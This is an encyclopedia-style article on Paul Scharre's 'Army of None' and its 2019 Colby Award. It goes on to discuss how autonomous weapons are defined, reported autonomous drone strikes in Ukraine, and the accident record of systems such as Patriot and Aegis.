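# Paul Scharre's "Army of None" and the 2019 William E. Colby Award

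## The Colby Award and its 2019 winner

Norwich University, a private military college in Northfield, Vermont, gives the William E. Colby Award each year to a first book on military history, intelligence or international affairs. The 2019 award, announced on 23 April, went to *Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* by Paul Scharre. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was then running the technology program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An autonomous weapon, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing them. Scharre examines how far armed forces should go in building and using such weapons.

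The award was worth $5,000. Associated Press' *War veteran Paul Scharre wins award for book 'Army of None'* lists two runners-up: *Facts and Fears* by James Clapper, a former US director of national intelligence, and *War on Peace* by Ronan Farrow, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter. Norwich University planned to present the award at its Military Writers' Symposium on 24 and 25 September 2019, according to VermontBiz's *Norwich University welcomes authors at military writers' symposium and Todd Lecture event* (2019). The program put Scharre on a panel about future battlegrounds with Benedetta Berti, head of policy planning in the NATO secretary general's office, and Peter Warren Singer, who writes on robotics and cyberwar. A brochure from Norwich University (2020) confirms that Scharre spoke at the symposium, which drew an audience of 1,200.

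### How the prize works

The award grew out of that symposium. In 1996 Norwich invited a few writers to campus for two days of lectures and panels, among them the thriller writer W.E.B. Griffin, the historian Carlo D'Este and William Colby, a former director of the CIA. Colby died unexpectedly soon afterwards, and in April 1997 the university renamed the event after him. The first awards followed in 1999. Norwich University's *William E. Colby Military Writers' Award*, which gives this history, credits the idea to Russell Todd, a retired general and former president of the university, but the 2019 notice in VermontBiz names D'Este and Griffin as the founders. In 2019 the symposium went back to its original name, while the award kept Colby's. The symposium also moved from spring to fall that year, which is why the ceremony took place five months after Scharre's win.

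Norwich publishes the award's current rules, which differ at least in wording from those in force when Scharre won. In 2019 the prize was for a "first solo work" of fiction or nonfiction. It is now for a first book-length work, including poetry, and a co-written book qualifies if the first-listed author is a newcomer. It is unclear how strictly the judges applied the word "solo", since co-written books had won well before 2019, such as *The March Up* by Bing West and Ray Smith in 2004.

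Under the current rules, a publisher, agent or other promoter nominates the book. Authors cannot nominate themselves. The nominator pays $60 and mails ten copies by the end of December. Volunteers read every eligible entry, and the five with the highest scores go to a selection committee, which picks the winner. The criteria are depth of research, significance, clarity of subject matter and quality of writing. Norwich University describes the committee in one place as five former winners and a chair, and in another as six former winners. D'Este chaired the committee until his death in November 2020, and the historian Alex Kershaw succeeded him, according to VermontBiz's *Historian and bestselling author Kershaw named Colby Award selection committee chair*. Neither is on the list of winners, so counting the chair as the sixth former winner does not quite reconcile the two descriptions.

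Under a current rule, judges are supposed to assess a book without regard to its author's biography. If that rule applied in 2019, Scharre's service in two wars should not have affected the decision, although the Associated Press put it in the headline of its story and more than one review opened with it.

The judges' reasons for choosing *Army of None* over the other finalists are not public. The announcement from Scharre's employer, CNAS's *Paul Scharre Wins Colby Award for Book "Army of None"* (2019), includes a comment from Scharre and a warm one from a senior colleague, Ely Ratner, but none from a judge. The chair did comment publicly on the winner in some other years. Kershaw called the 2022 winner, Wesley Morgan's *The Hardest Place*, "a brilliant and important story of modern war" in a statement published by Penguin Random House, and D'Este commented on the 2015 winner in VermontBiz's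 *Norwich University names biographer of WWI hero Sergeant Alvin York winner*. Both chairs praised the winning books but gave little information about how the committee compared the finalists.

### The other winners

*Army of None* is an unusual Colby winner. Between 1999 and 2026 the prize went to 35 books, four of them novels, with two winners in seven of the earlier years. At least seven of the books are about the Second World War, including James Bradley's *Flags of Our Fathers*, and another seven are about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, including Dexter Filkins's *The Forever War* and Marcus Luttrell's *Lone Survivor*. Several more are about Vietnam. The 2018 winner was a study of Union soldiers in the last year of the American Civil War. The most recent winner, according to Norwich University's *The Road to Cisterna*, is David Lyle Williams's history of a US Ranger force that suffered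 devastating losses in Italy in 1944, based on accounts from more than 160 veterans.

*Army of None* is the only winner whose main subject is the future of war. It also covers accidents and arms control at length, and the two most similar winners, both later, are about those subjects. Adam Higginbotham's *Midnight in Chernobyl*, which won in 2020, is the history of an accident in a complicated and poorly understood machine. Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb*, which won in 2024, is about Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons. These awards are weak evidence of a change in the committee's taste, because it can only choose among the books that publishers send in, and since 2020 it has also picked a Vietnam novel and two Second World War histories.

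Many Colby winners are soldiers writing about what they saw, and Scharre had also been a soldier. When Morgan accepted the 2022 prize, he mentioned Scharre among past recipients as a Ranger who had served in the same Afghan province. Scharre was also the second winner connected to CNAS, after its former chief executive, Nathaniel Fick, who won in 2006 with a memoir of his service as a Marine officer.

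### Scharre's career and the book

The fullest account of Scharre's career is in Zhu and Long (2019), *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), a long review of the Chinese edition of *Army of None*. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, were two of that edition's three translators. They write that Scharre took a physics degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 2001, joined the 75th Ranger Regiment and deployed to Afghanistan three times. He then earned a master's degree in political economy and public policy before a tour in Iraq as a civil affairs specialist.

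From 2008 to 2013 Scharre worked on policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted DoD Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He then moved to CNAS, where he is now executive vice president and director of studies. He has since published a second book, *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

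Scharre had helped write the American rules on the weapons he describes in *Army of None*, so readers may reasonably wonder whether the book is biased. In his review *Army of None* (2018), Sean Welsh finds Scharre "sympathetic to the Pentagon point of view" but fair to supporters of a ban, whom he quotes at length. Welsh was most impressed by the on-record interviews, including those with former deputy secretary of defense Bob Work, officials of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the captain of a warship with the Aegis air defense system, and Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines.

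W. W. Norton published the hardcover in spring 2018 and the paperback on 5 March 2019, seven weeks before the award. The book has six parts. Scharre begins with robot swarms and the meaning of autonomy, then covers the weapons that armed forces have built or are developing. The third part is about how such systems fail, and the fourth uses stock-market crashes as a model for the danger of combat at machine speed. The last two cover the campaign for a ban, the moral arguments, and the record of arms control. Scharre mostly presents his interviewees' arguments and saves his own verdict for the end. He calls for restraint and for states to agree on which uses of autonomy go too far, but he does not support a complete ban.

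### Reception

The best-known endorsement came from Bill Gates, who put *Army of None* among his five favorite books of 2018. Time (2018) quoted Gates calling it "hard to put down" and crediting Scharre with presenting both the pros and cons of machine-driven warfare. Zhu and Long add that it quickly reached Amazon's bestseller list for military books. Much of this attention came before the Colby committee announced its choice, so the prize mostly confirmed the book's existing reputation.

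Most reviewers recommended the book, and they came from camps that do not usually agree. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, praised it in *Foreign Affairs* for getting past the clichés about killer robots. Michael Klare, in his review *Army of None* (2018) for the Arms Control Association's magazine, called the book essential reading. Writing in the month of publication, Carvin (2018) predicted in *War Machines* that it would be "the most important general-audience book on this topic" for at least a decade.

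The criticisms are more informative than the praise, partly because they conflict. Frank Hoffman of the National Defense University, a US military college, thought Scharre too cautious. In *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, Hoffman (2018) recommended the book but wished it had examined the military opportunities as rigorously as the ethical worries. He asked what happens if a rival with no such scruples gets ahead, and he warned readers not to expect anything on how forces should reorganize around the new systems. Peter Burt raised nearly the opposite concern in *Book review* (2018), published by Drone Wars UK, a British group critical of armed drones. He objected to the argument that precision weapons have reduced casualties and that autonomous ones might do the same. He wrote that Scharre never explores the reply that governments may go to war more readily if they expect fewer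 casualties. This omission matters because a weapon that kills fewer bystanders per strike can still lead to more deaths if it makes strikes more frequent, and comparing single attacks doesn't reveal this effect.

Other objections concern what the book omits or covers only briefly. Carvin wanted it to discuss what would happen to joint operations if America's allies could not keep up with its autonomous weapons, or if secrecy prevented their systems from working together. She also disliked the constant film references, because the weapons will look nothing like the Terminator. The Economist's *When weapons can think for themselves* saw enforcement as the weak point, because arms control needs verification and autonomy lies mostly in software, which inspectors cannot easily see. Scharre makes the same point about software, so the reviewer's real disagreement is with how hopeful he remains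 despite this. Welsh thought Scharre a little dismissive of machines' ability to make moral decisions, and disclosed that this was his own field of research.

The sharpest criticism comes from the Chinese review, by Zhu and Long. They admire the book, especially its chapters on ethics, and say that Scharre shows a concern for humanity as a whole that goes beyond the American point of view. But they object that he suggests autonomous weapons will favor the great powers at first and weaker states later without explaining how, and that he lists four options for arms control without developing them. They also accuse him of American bias, citing the label "rogue states" for countries such as Syria, the use of the Japanese name for islands that China also claims, and some harsh remarks about Russian disinformation and Chinese surveillance. Zhu and Long are at a Chinese military university and could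 hardly have ignored those passages, so their complaint is little evidence of a flaw in Scharre's analysis. Their criticism about the four options is stronger, because the case for restraint without a full ban depends on them.

The clearest evidence of the book's role in teaching is that people recommended it to soldiers. From the Green Notebook's *Will Machines Change War as We Know It?* (2018), a post on a military leadership blog, recommended it to any leader trying to understand autonomous systems. In the journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Air Force lieutenant Nathaniel Lewis's review *Army of None* called it a must-read for anyone who works with such systems. Norwich runs its symposium partly so that its students can meet military writers, so the prize gave future officers a chance to meet Scharre. According to Norwich University's *Symposium History*, the university devoted the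 whole 2022 event to the arming of artificial intelligence, though the subject was prominent enough by then that Scharre's book need not have prompted the choice.

All this shows that the book found readers, including some in the military and some in China, but a prize or a good review cannot show whether it changed any government's policy. Reviews that appeared within months of publication were too early to detect such an effect. Scharre's documented influence on policy came through the 2012 directive, which preceded the book by six years and which Lewis rightly treats as the work of an official. Scharre has also testified to the armed services committees of Congress and taken part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. He could have shaped policy through that access without writing a book, so it is very hard to say what *Army of None* added.

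## What makes a weapon autonomous

Scharre's call for restraint only works if people can tell an autonomous weapon from an ordinary guided missile. This is hard because missiles have steered themselves onto targets for decades. He worked out his approach before he wrote the book. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Scharre (2015) argued that people use the word "autonomy" for three different things.

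One dimension of autonomy is the task that the machine performs on its own. A self-driving car drives itself, but a person still chooses the destination, so calling the car autonomous means little without naming the task. The second dimension is the machine's relation to people. A machine can do part of a task and then wait for someone's input (human "in the loop"), do all of it while someone watches and can step in ("on the loop"), or do all of it when nobody can step in ("out of the loop"). The third dimension is the machine's complexity, which ranges from tripwires through rule-based devices, such as programmable thermostats, to machines that learn. Scharre doubts that anyone can draw clear lines between these levels of complexity.

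These dimensions vary independently, so an autonomous machine need not be an intelligent one. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and both operate without human involvement once someone has set them. The mine is far more dangerous only because its task is different. Better AI therefore does not by itself move decisions from people to machines, since somebody has to hand over the task.

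Scharre called "full autonomy" a meaningless term because no machine performs every military task. The term "fully autonomous weapon" is narrower and refers to a weapon that performs one task, selecting and attacking targets, without anyone being able to intervene.

### Who decides and who can stop it

An attack has roughly four steps: searching an area, detecting a possible target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. Guided weapons automate the last step by homing in on the target, and many also automate much of the searching and detecting. They are not autonomous if a person still decides whether to attack. If the weapon decides, its class depends on whether a person can stop it.

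| Class | Search and detect | Decide on the target | Attack | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Person or machine | Person | Machine | Sometimes |
| Supervised autonomous | Machine | Machine | Machine | Yes |
| Fully autonomous | Machine | Machine | Machine | No |

The "sometimes" in the first row causes a lot of confusion. Homing missiles are semi-autonomous because a person picks the target before launch, even though many of them can't be recalled afterward and people are out of the loop in that sense.

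### Five weapons

Scharre described several real weapons in a 2018 talk about the book at the Carnegie Council. The simplest was HARM, a semi-autonomous high-speed missile that American aircraft fire at enemy radars. The pilot knows that a particular radar is there and launches the missile, which then senses the radar's signal and steers toward it. The idea goes back to a German torpedo of the Second World War that detected the sound of Allied ships' propellers.

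The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is much more sophisticated than HARM but belongs to the same class. A person picks out an enemy ship, perhaps from satellite imagery, and launches the missile at it. LRASM has more freedom than HARM in how it travels, because it can plot its own route around unexpected threats, but no more freedom in what it attacks.

Phalanx is a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. People normally decide when it fires. However, an enemy could launch more missiles than a crew can handle, so the gun also has an automatic mode in which it shoots at anything that matches certain speeds, altitudes and radar signatures. In that mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon, because the crew is on board and can switch it off. This supervision may be limited in practice, because the mode is meant for attacks that come too fast for people to make each decision.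 At least 30 countries use similar defenses, including Patriot and Aegis.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, also attacks radars, but whoever launches it does not need to know where they are. It can stay in the air for up to two and a half hours, searching over hundreds of kilometers, and it is fully autonomous because it attacks the radars it finds without human approval. (The published transcript has Scharre contrasting the Harpy with the "Harop", another Israeli drone, but he clearly means HARM.) Israel has transferred the Harpy to Turkey, China, India and South Korea, and China has reportedly built its own version.

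HARM and the Harpy have similar targets and differ mainly in how freely they can search for them. Scharre compares the homing missile to a police dog that an officer sends after one fleeing suspect, and the wide-ranging weapon to a stray that decides for itself whom to attack. The pilot who fires HARM knows about a specific radar, while the person who launches a Harpy only guesses that there are radars somewhere in the area. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the more likely the weapon is to encounter something its launcher did not expect, or the situation is to have changed since launch. There is no obvious distance at which a homing missile becomes autonomous, but the difference between these two weapons is large enough to be clear.

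Few armed forces use wide-ranging weapons, although such weapons have existed for decades. Scharre explains this with the example of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a fully autonomous weapon that the US Navy had in the 1980s. The missile flew over the horizon and searched in a pattern for Soviet ships. People familiar with it told him that the Navy struggled to find a use for it. A ship carried only a few of these expensive missiles and could not get one back, so it made little sense to launch one without knowing where the enemy was. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. Scharre expected drones to make such searches more practical, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home.

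### The Pentagon's definition

DoD Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped draft, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way he does. Its glossary describes an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. This includes supervised weapons, so the term covers Phalanx in automatic mode as well as the Harpy. The glossary has no separate term for weapons that nobody can stop.

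The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the new text and found the core definition unchanged. He thought the most significant clarification was a new definition of "specific target group". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but the old directive did not define the latter term. The new one defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla or formation of tanks, and excludes general types of target, such as one model of tank. A missile that an operator sends against a particular flotilla can therefore be semi-autonomous even if it selects which ship to hit, while a missile that searches for any ship of a certain type is autonomous.

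Some missiles only lock on to a target after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. If a crew fired the same missile over the horizon in the hope of finding a target, it would be much closer to the old Tomahawk.

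The directive permits autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects rather than people. This exemption covers Phalanx. The directive does not apply to mines, even though no person decides when one goes off.

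The 2023 version also tightened the limits on searching. The 2012 version limited only the time, but now a weapon must complete its attacks within both a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request the operator's input. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no limits on time and area. But the rule would not necessarily exclude a weapon like the Harpy, because a commander can intend a very large search area.

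The Pentagon appears not to have revised the directive since then, but its wording is now disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's public dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 was also partly about terms, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2026) in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon prefers "autonomous weapon systems". If "fully autonomous" has its usual sense of a human out of the loop, the Pentagon's term is broader because it also includes supervised weapons such as Phalanx, so a restriction using one term would not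 cover the same weapons as a restriction using the other.

Horowitz and Kahn both worked on defense policy at the Pentagon. They complain that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a Terminator that decides whom to kill. They prefer to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets. They distinguish these weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders, who decide whether to go ahead. They also doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would add much to autonomous weapons at present. A weapon's onboard software needs a narrow, well-bounded function, and a general-purpose model would make it much harder to test.

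Much of this fits with Scharre's view, since he also rejects a simple division between autonomous and non-autonomous machines. But degrees of discretion that people can recognize only case by case are awkward to write into rules.

The Pentagon still has to say which weapons need senior approval, and establishing who selected a target is easier than measuring how much discretion a weapon had. Diplomats have had the same difficulty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses the report that a UN expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. The report characterizes these weapons but, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, does not yet define them.

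### Bakhmut, 2024

In 2018 Scharre told his Carnegie audience that people still controlled armed drones, though he expected the technology to change that. Two reports from the war in Ukraine suggest that this change has now happened.

New Scientist published the earlier case on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine about a single test two years before. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the company's quadcopters flew a programmed route to the front line and then switched to an AI-controlled "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives the number of quadcopters as ten. Kokhanovskyy said there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even video,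 according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

If this account is right, people chose the area and the time, and the software chose what to attack. Nobody could intervene, so the drones were fully autonomous. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw, so they also had more discretion than a Harpy, which only attacks radars.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes mainly from the head of the company that made the drones, who has an interest in saying they worked. Nobody watched the attacks. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that its drones had killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, where soldiers could easily have died in other ways. Kokhanovskyy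 says his company has not repeated the test.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that one of the drones had operated without a pilot. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

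Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence. The drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage found cameras but no antennas, along with small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of target it could recognize. These accounts all come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

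These drones may also offer a way around the Navy's old problem with the Tomahawk. Scharre thought drones would make wide searches affordable because they could come back. These do not, but they are cheap enough that it matters less if one finds nothing. Without a radio link, there is also no signal for defenders to jam and no pilot to hunt.

It is less clear that the drone was fully autonomous in the way the Harpy is. An operator apparently programmed it to fly to a specific gas station, and as it approached, the software picked the final target, such as a propane tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in The San Juan Daily Star, called it "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects. Nobody could stop it, but the same is true of many homing missiles. The drone's classification depends on whether the operator or the software selected the target.

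The directive does not bind Russia, but its definition of a specific target group helps classify the drone. The tanks at one gas station are arguably a discrete group, like a particular formation of armored vehicles, in which case the drone was semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank, it was looking for a general type of target and was fully autonomous. The published accounts do not establish how far it would have searched if it had found nothing at the station. If Kokhanovskyy described the drones in the Bakhmut test accurately, they were fully autonomous on either reading.

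According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby, so the three people did not die because the software mistook them for a target. A semi-autonomous missile could have made the same error. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That fairly describes the propane tanks, but the operators also selected the gas station, and the drone killed three people close to where they had sent it.

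## Accidents and unintended escalation

Scharre thinks safety matters just as much as the legal and moral questions that take up much of the debate about autonomous weapons. A weapon could comply with the laws of war nearly all the time and still cause a disaster when it malfunctions. He made this case most fully in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a CNAS paper, and reused much of the paper, sometimes word for word, in *Army of None*.

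The argument starts from the limits of testing. Rigorous testing has in some cases cut software's error rate to 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines, but at that rate the 24 million lines in the F-35 fighter would still contain 2,400 to 12,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in its space shuttle software, but that took teams of engineers a great deal of work on only about 500,000 lines. Some faults only show up when a machine meets a situation that its testers didn't think of. In 2007 the computers of eight F-22 fighters crashed as the planes crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots got back to land by following a tanker aircraft that had an older system. In war, an enemy is also looking for such faults.

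Any weapon can fail, and the harm depends partly on how long the failure lasts. If a person approves each attack, that person can stop the weapon after its first mistake. A fully autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's armament, speed and range as well as on human control. A Harpy has more damage potential than a homing missile because it has hours rather than minutes to find a wrong target. It can hit only one target, though, whereas a reusable drone with many missiles could hit several.

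Identical weapons run identical software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Replacing soldiers with machines that make fewer errors on average could therefore still expose an armed force to a much worse disaster.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an army has 100 weapons, each with an independent 1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one. The chance of more than five failures is about one in 1,900, and the chance that all 100 fail is effectively zero. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a single fault that disables the safeguards on every weapon. The expected number of failures is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 100. If engineers halved the chance of that fault, the expected number of failures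 would also halve, but there would still be a 0.5% chance that all the weapons failed together.

This shows only that a low average error rate can't rule out a dangerous shared fault, not that real weapons are likely to have one. Semi-autonomous weapons also share software, but the person approving each attack guards against such faults. Scharre may also overstate how independent people's mistakes are. Soldiers share training, doctrine and orders, and an army can teach all its crews the same bad habit.

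### Are accidents inevitable?

Scharre's pessimism about testing draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each failure causes the next so quickly that people have little time to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents". They may be rare, but such a system will have one if it runs long enough.

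The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have alerted the operators. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after more than two hours.

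Other researchers study organizations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They attribute the safety of these "high-reliability organizations" to skilled staff, constant attention to what might go wrong and a habit of learning from near misses. Scharre's main example is SUBSAFE, a program that the US Navy set up after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Inspectors check every safety-critical part repeatedly over the life of the vessel. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, but when Scharre wrote the book it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one.

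Scharre admits that SUBSAFE's record should not be possible if normal accident theory were right, but he doubts that autonomous weapons could match it. In the 2016 paper he called it "effectively impossible" to impose such standards on every autonomous weapon in many countries, and pointed out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. SUBSAFE is also a weaker guide to war than to peacetime, because its record is about losses outside combat, whereas autonomous weapons would do their most dangerous work while an enemy was trying to make them fail.

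### The Patriot shootdowns

The best real-world evidence comes from the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Soldiers call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces "fratricide".

In late March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed. The battery was in semi-autonomous mode, so the crew still had to approve the shot, and they had about a minute to decide. They accepted the computer's classification, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado. Within two days an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot whose radar had locked on to the plane. The strike destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

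The Army responded by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched them to ready. But it left the automatic mode on for ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to make every decision. On 2 April a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, two missiles launched. Their sensors searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw them coming but could not escape.

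Patriots also successfully engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces, so two of their 11 engagements were fratricides. *Army of None* gives the figure as three out of 12 because it includes the F-16's attack on the radar. The rate is much lower as a share of all the chances to misidentify a friendly plane. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot batteries, which created millions of those chances. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would have meant hundreds of fratricides.

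John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the accidents for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), which CNAS published with a preface by Scharre, Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could tolerate a high risk of error because they were preparing for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot used similar logic in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are much easier to make. Its automatic mode was also mostly all-or-nothing and gave crews few points at which to influence it.

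Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent, and the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. Crews learned rote drills instead of how to question the computer. Army investigators later criticized a culture of "trusting the system without question". Scharre's contrast between varied people and identical machines leaves out this kind of shared human error. Hawley had warned about most of this in a 1992 paper. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the official rules about human control.

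Neither shootdown involved a fully autonomous weapon. The battery that hit the Tornado was semi-autonomous, and the one that hit the F/A-18 was in a supervised autonomous mode. The accidents are therefore direct evidence that people can be a poor safeguard, but not that a weapon is worse without them. Scharre replies that people did eventually stop the failures. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and they fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop would have kept misidentifying aircraft, as it did the Tornado. This is plausible, because Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly planes in training. But he is guessing about a weapon that did not exist, and the people in charge intervened effectively only after two fatal accidents.

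### The Navy's Aegis

Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air defense system, which is also highly automated. According to a reader's notes on the book, Aegis commanders write rules, called doctrines, that set how much the system may do by itself in different situations. The automation is supposed to carry out the commander's intentions, whereas a Patriot crew in automatic mode mostly had to accept the designers' choices. If Scharre is right, a weapon's safety depends on the organization that uses it as well as on how autonomous it is.

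But in July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the plane was climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines the case in *Machine Failing* (2024). The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out by comparing readings during a fight. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

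The *Vincennes* accident counts against the view that human control is enough, because people made the fatal decision even though the computer had the right information. It does not refute Scharre's contrast, since it happened 15 years before the Patriot shootdowns and the Navy had time to learn from it.

Scharre prefers to combine automation with human judgment. His example is C-RAM, a gun system the Army developed after the Patriot accidents to defend American bases against rockets and mortar shells. The software marks off zones around friendly aircraft that the gun must not fire into, and a person also checks each target before authorizing the shot. An accident then requires both safeguards to fail at once, but this works only when people have time to check.

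### Were the accidents avoidable?

Ding thinks both theories of accidents start too late, because they concentrate on what happens once a system is in service. He argues that many of the important mistakes occur years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system, and the soldiers who will use it first try it near the end. By then it is often too late or too expensive to change the design.

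The Tornado shootdown fits this account well. Patriot had struggled to identify friendly aircraft in training exercises, and tests had shown that it could mistake a plane for an anti-radiation missile. The Army and the contractor, Raytheon, had not fixed either problem. Ding also cites an earlier failure in 1991, when a Patriot in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The longer the Patriot's computer ran, the less accurate its timing became. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that crews would restart the computer more often than they did.

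Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accident theory better, because the false radar track was hard to foresee. His evidence that better procurement prevents accidents is also thin. It comes mainly from software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Engineers who worked closely with its users fixed an overload within 12 hours. But flight-planning software does not choose targets, and Ding acknowledges that the evacuation was a single mission.

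Hawley's account weakens Scharre's claim that accidents are inevitable more than it weakens the rest of his argument. If the Army had listened to its crews earlier, the Tornado's crew might have lived. But a known fault left in the software is still present in every copy, and bad procurement makes it more likely that such faults will remain. Scharre and Hawley also disagree partly in emphasis. Scharre mentions that the Army had found the misidentification problem and not corrected it, and Hawley both calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" and blames the waterfall method.

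In *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a report from CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, Lawrence Lewis counts fratricide and mistaken attacks on civilians among the "serious and immediate risks". He also lists the lack of a person to override the machine as something that testers should worry about. The report is therefore less of a challenge to Scharre's argument than it first appears, even though Lewis concludes that the real risk from the commonly voiced concerns is low. Those concerns are that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He discusses accidents separately. His low rating partly depends on general AI being a distant prospect, an assumption that looks much weaker in late 2026.

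Lewis disagrees with Scharre about where human control comes from. He thinks it depends less on the person who approves each shot than on what happens beforehand, including planning, training and the rules for using force. In Afghanistan, international forces reduced the civilian casualties they caused partly by making important decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. Commanders could limit an autonomous weapon in the same way, by choosing when and where to use it. This would make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't help anyone stop a weapon that had begun to fail.

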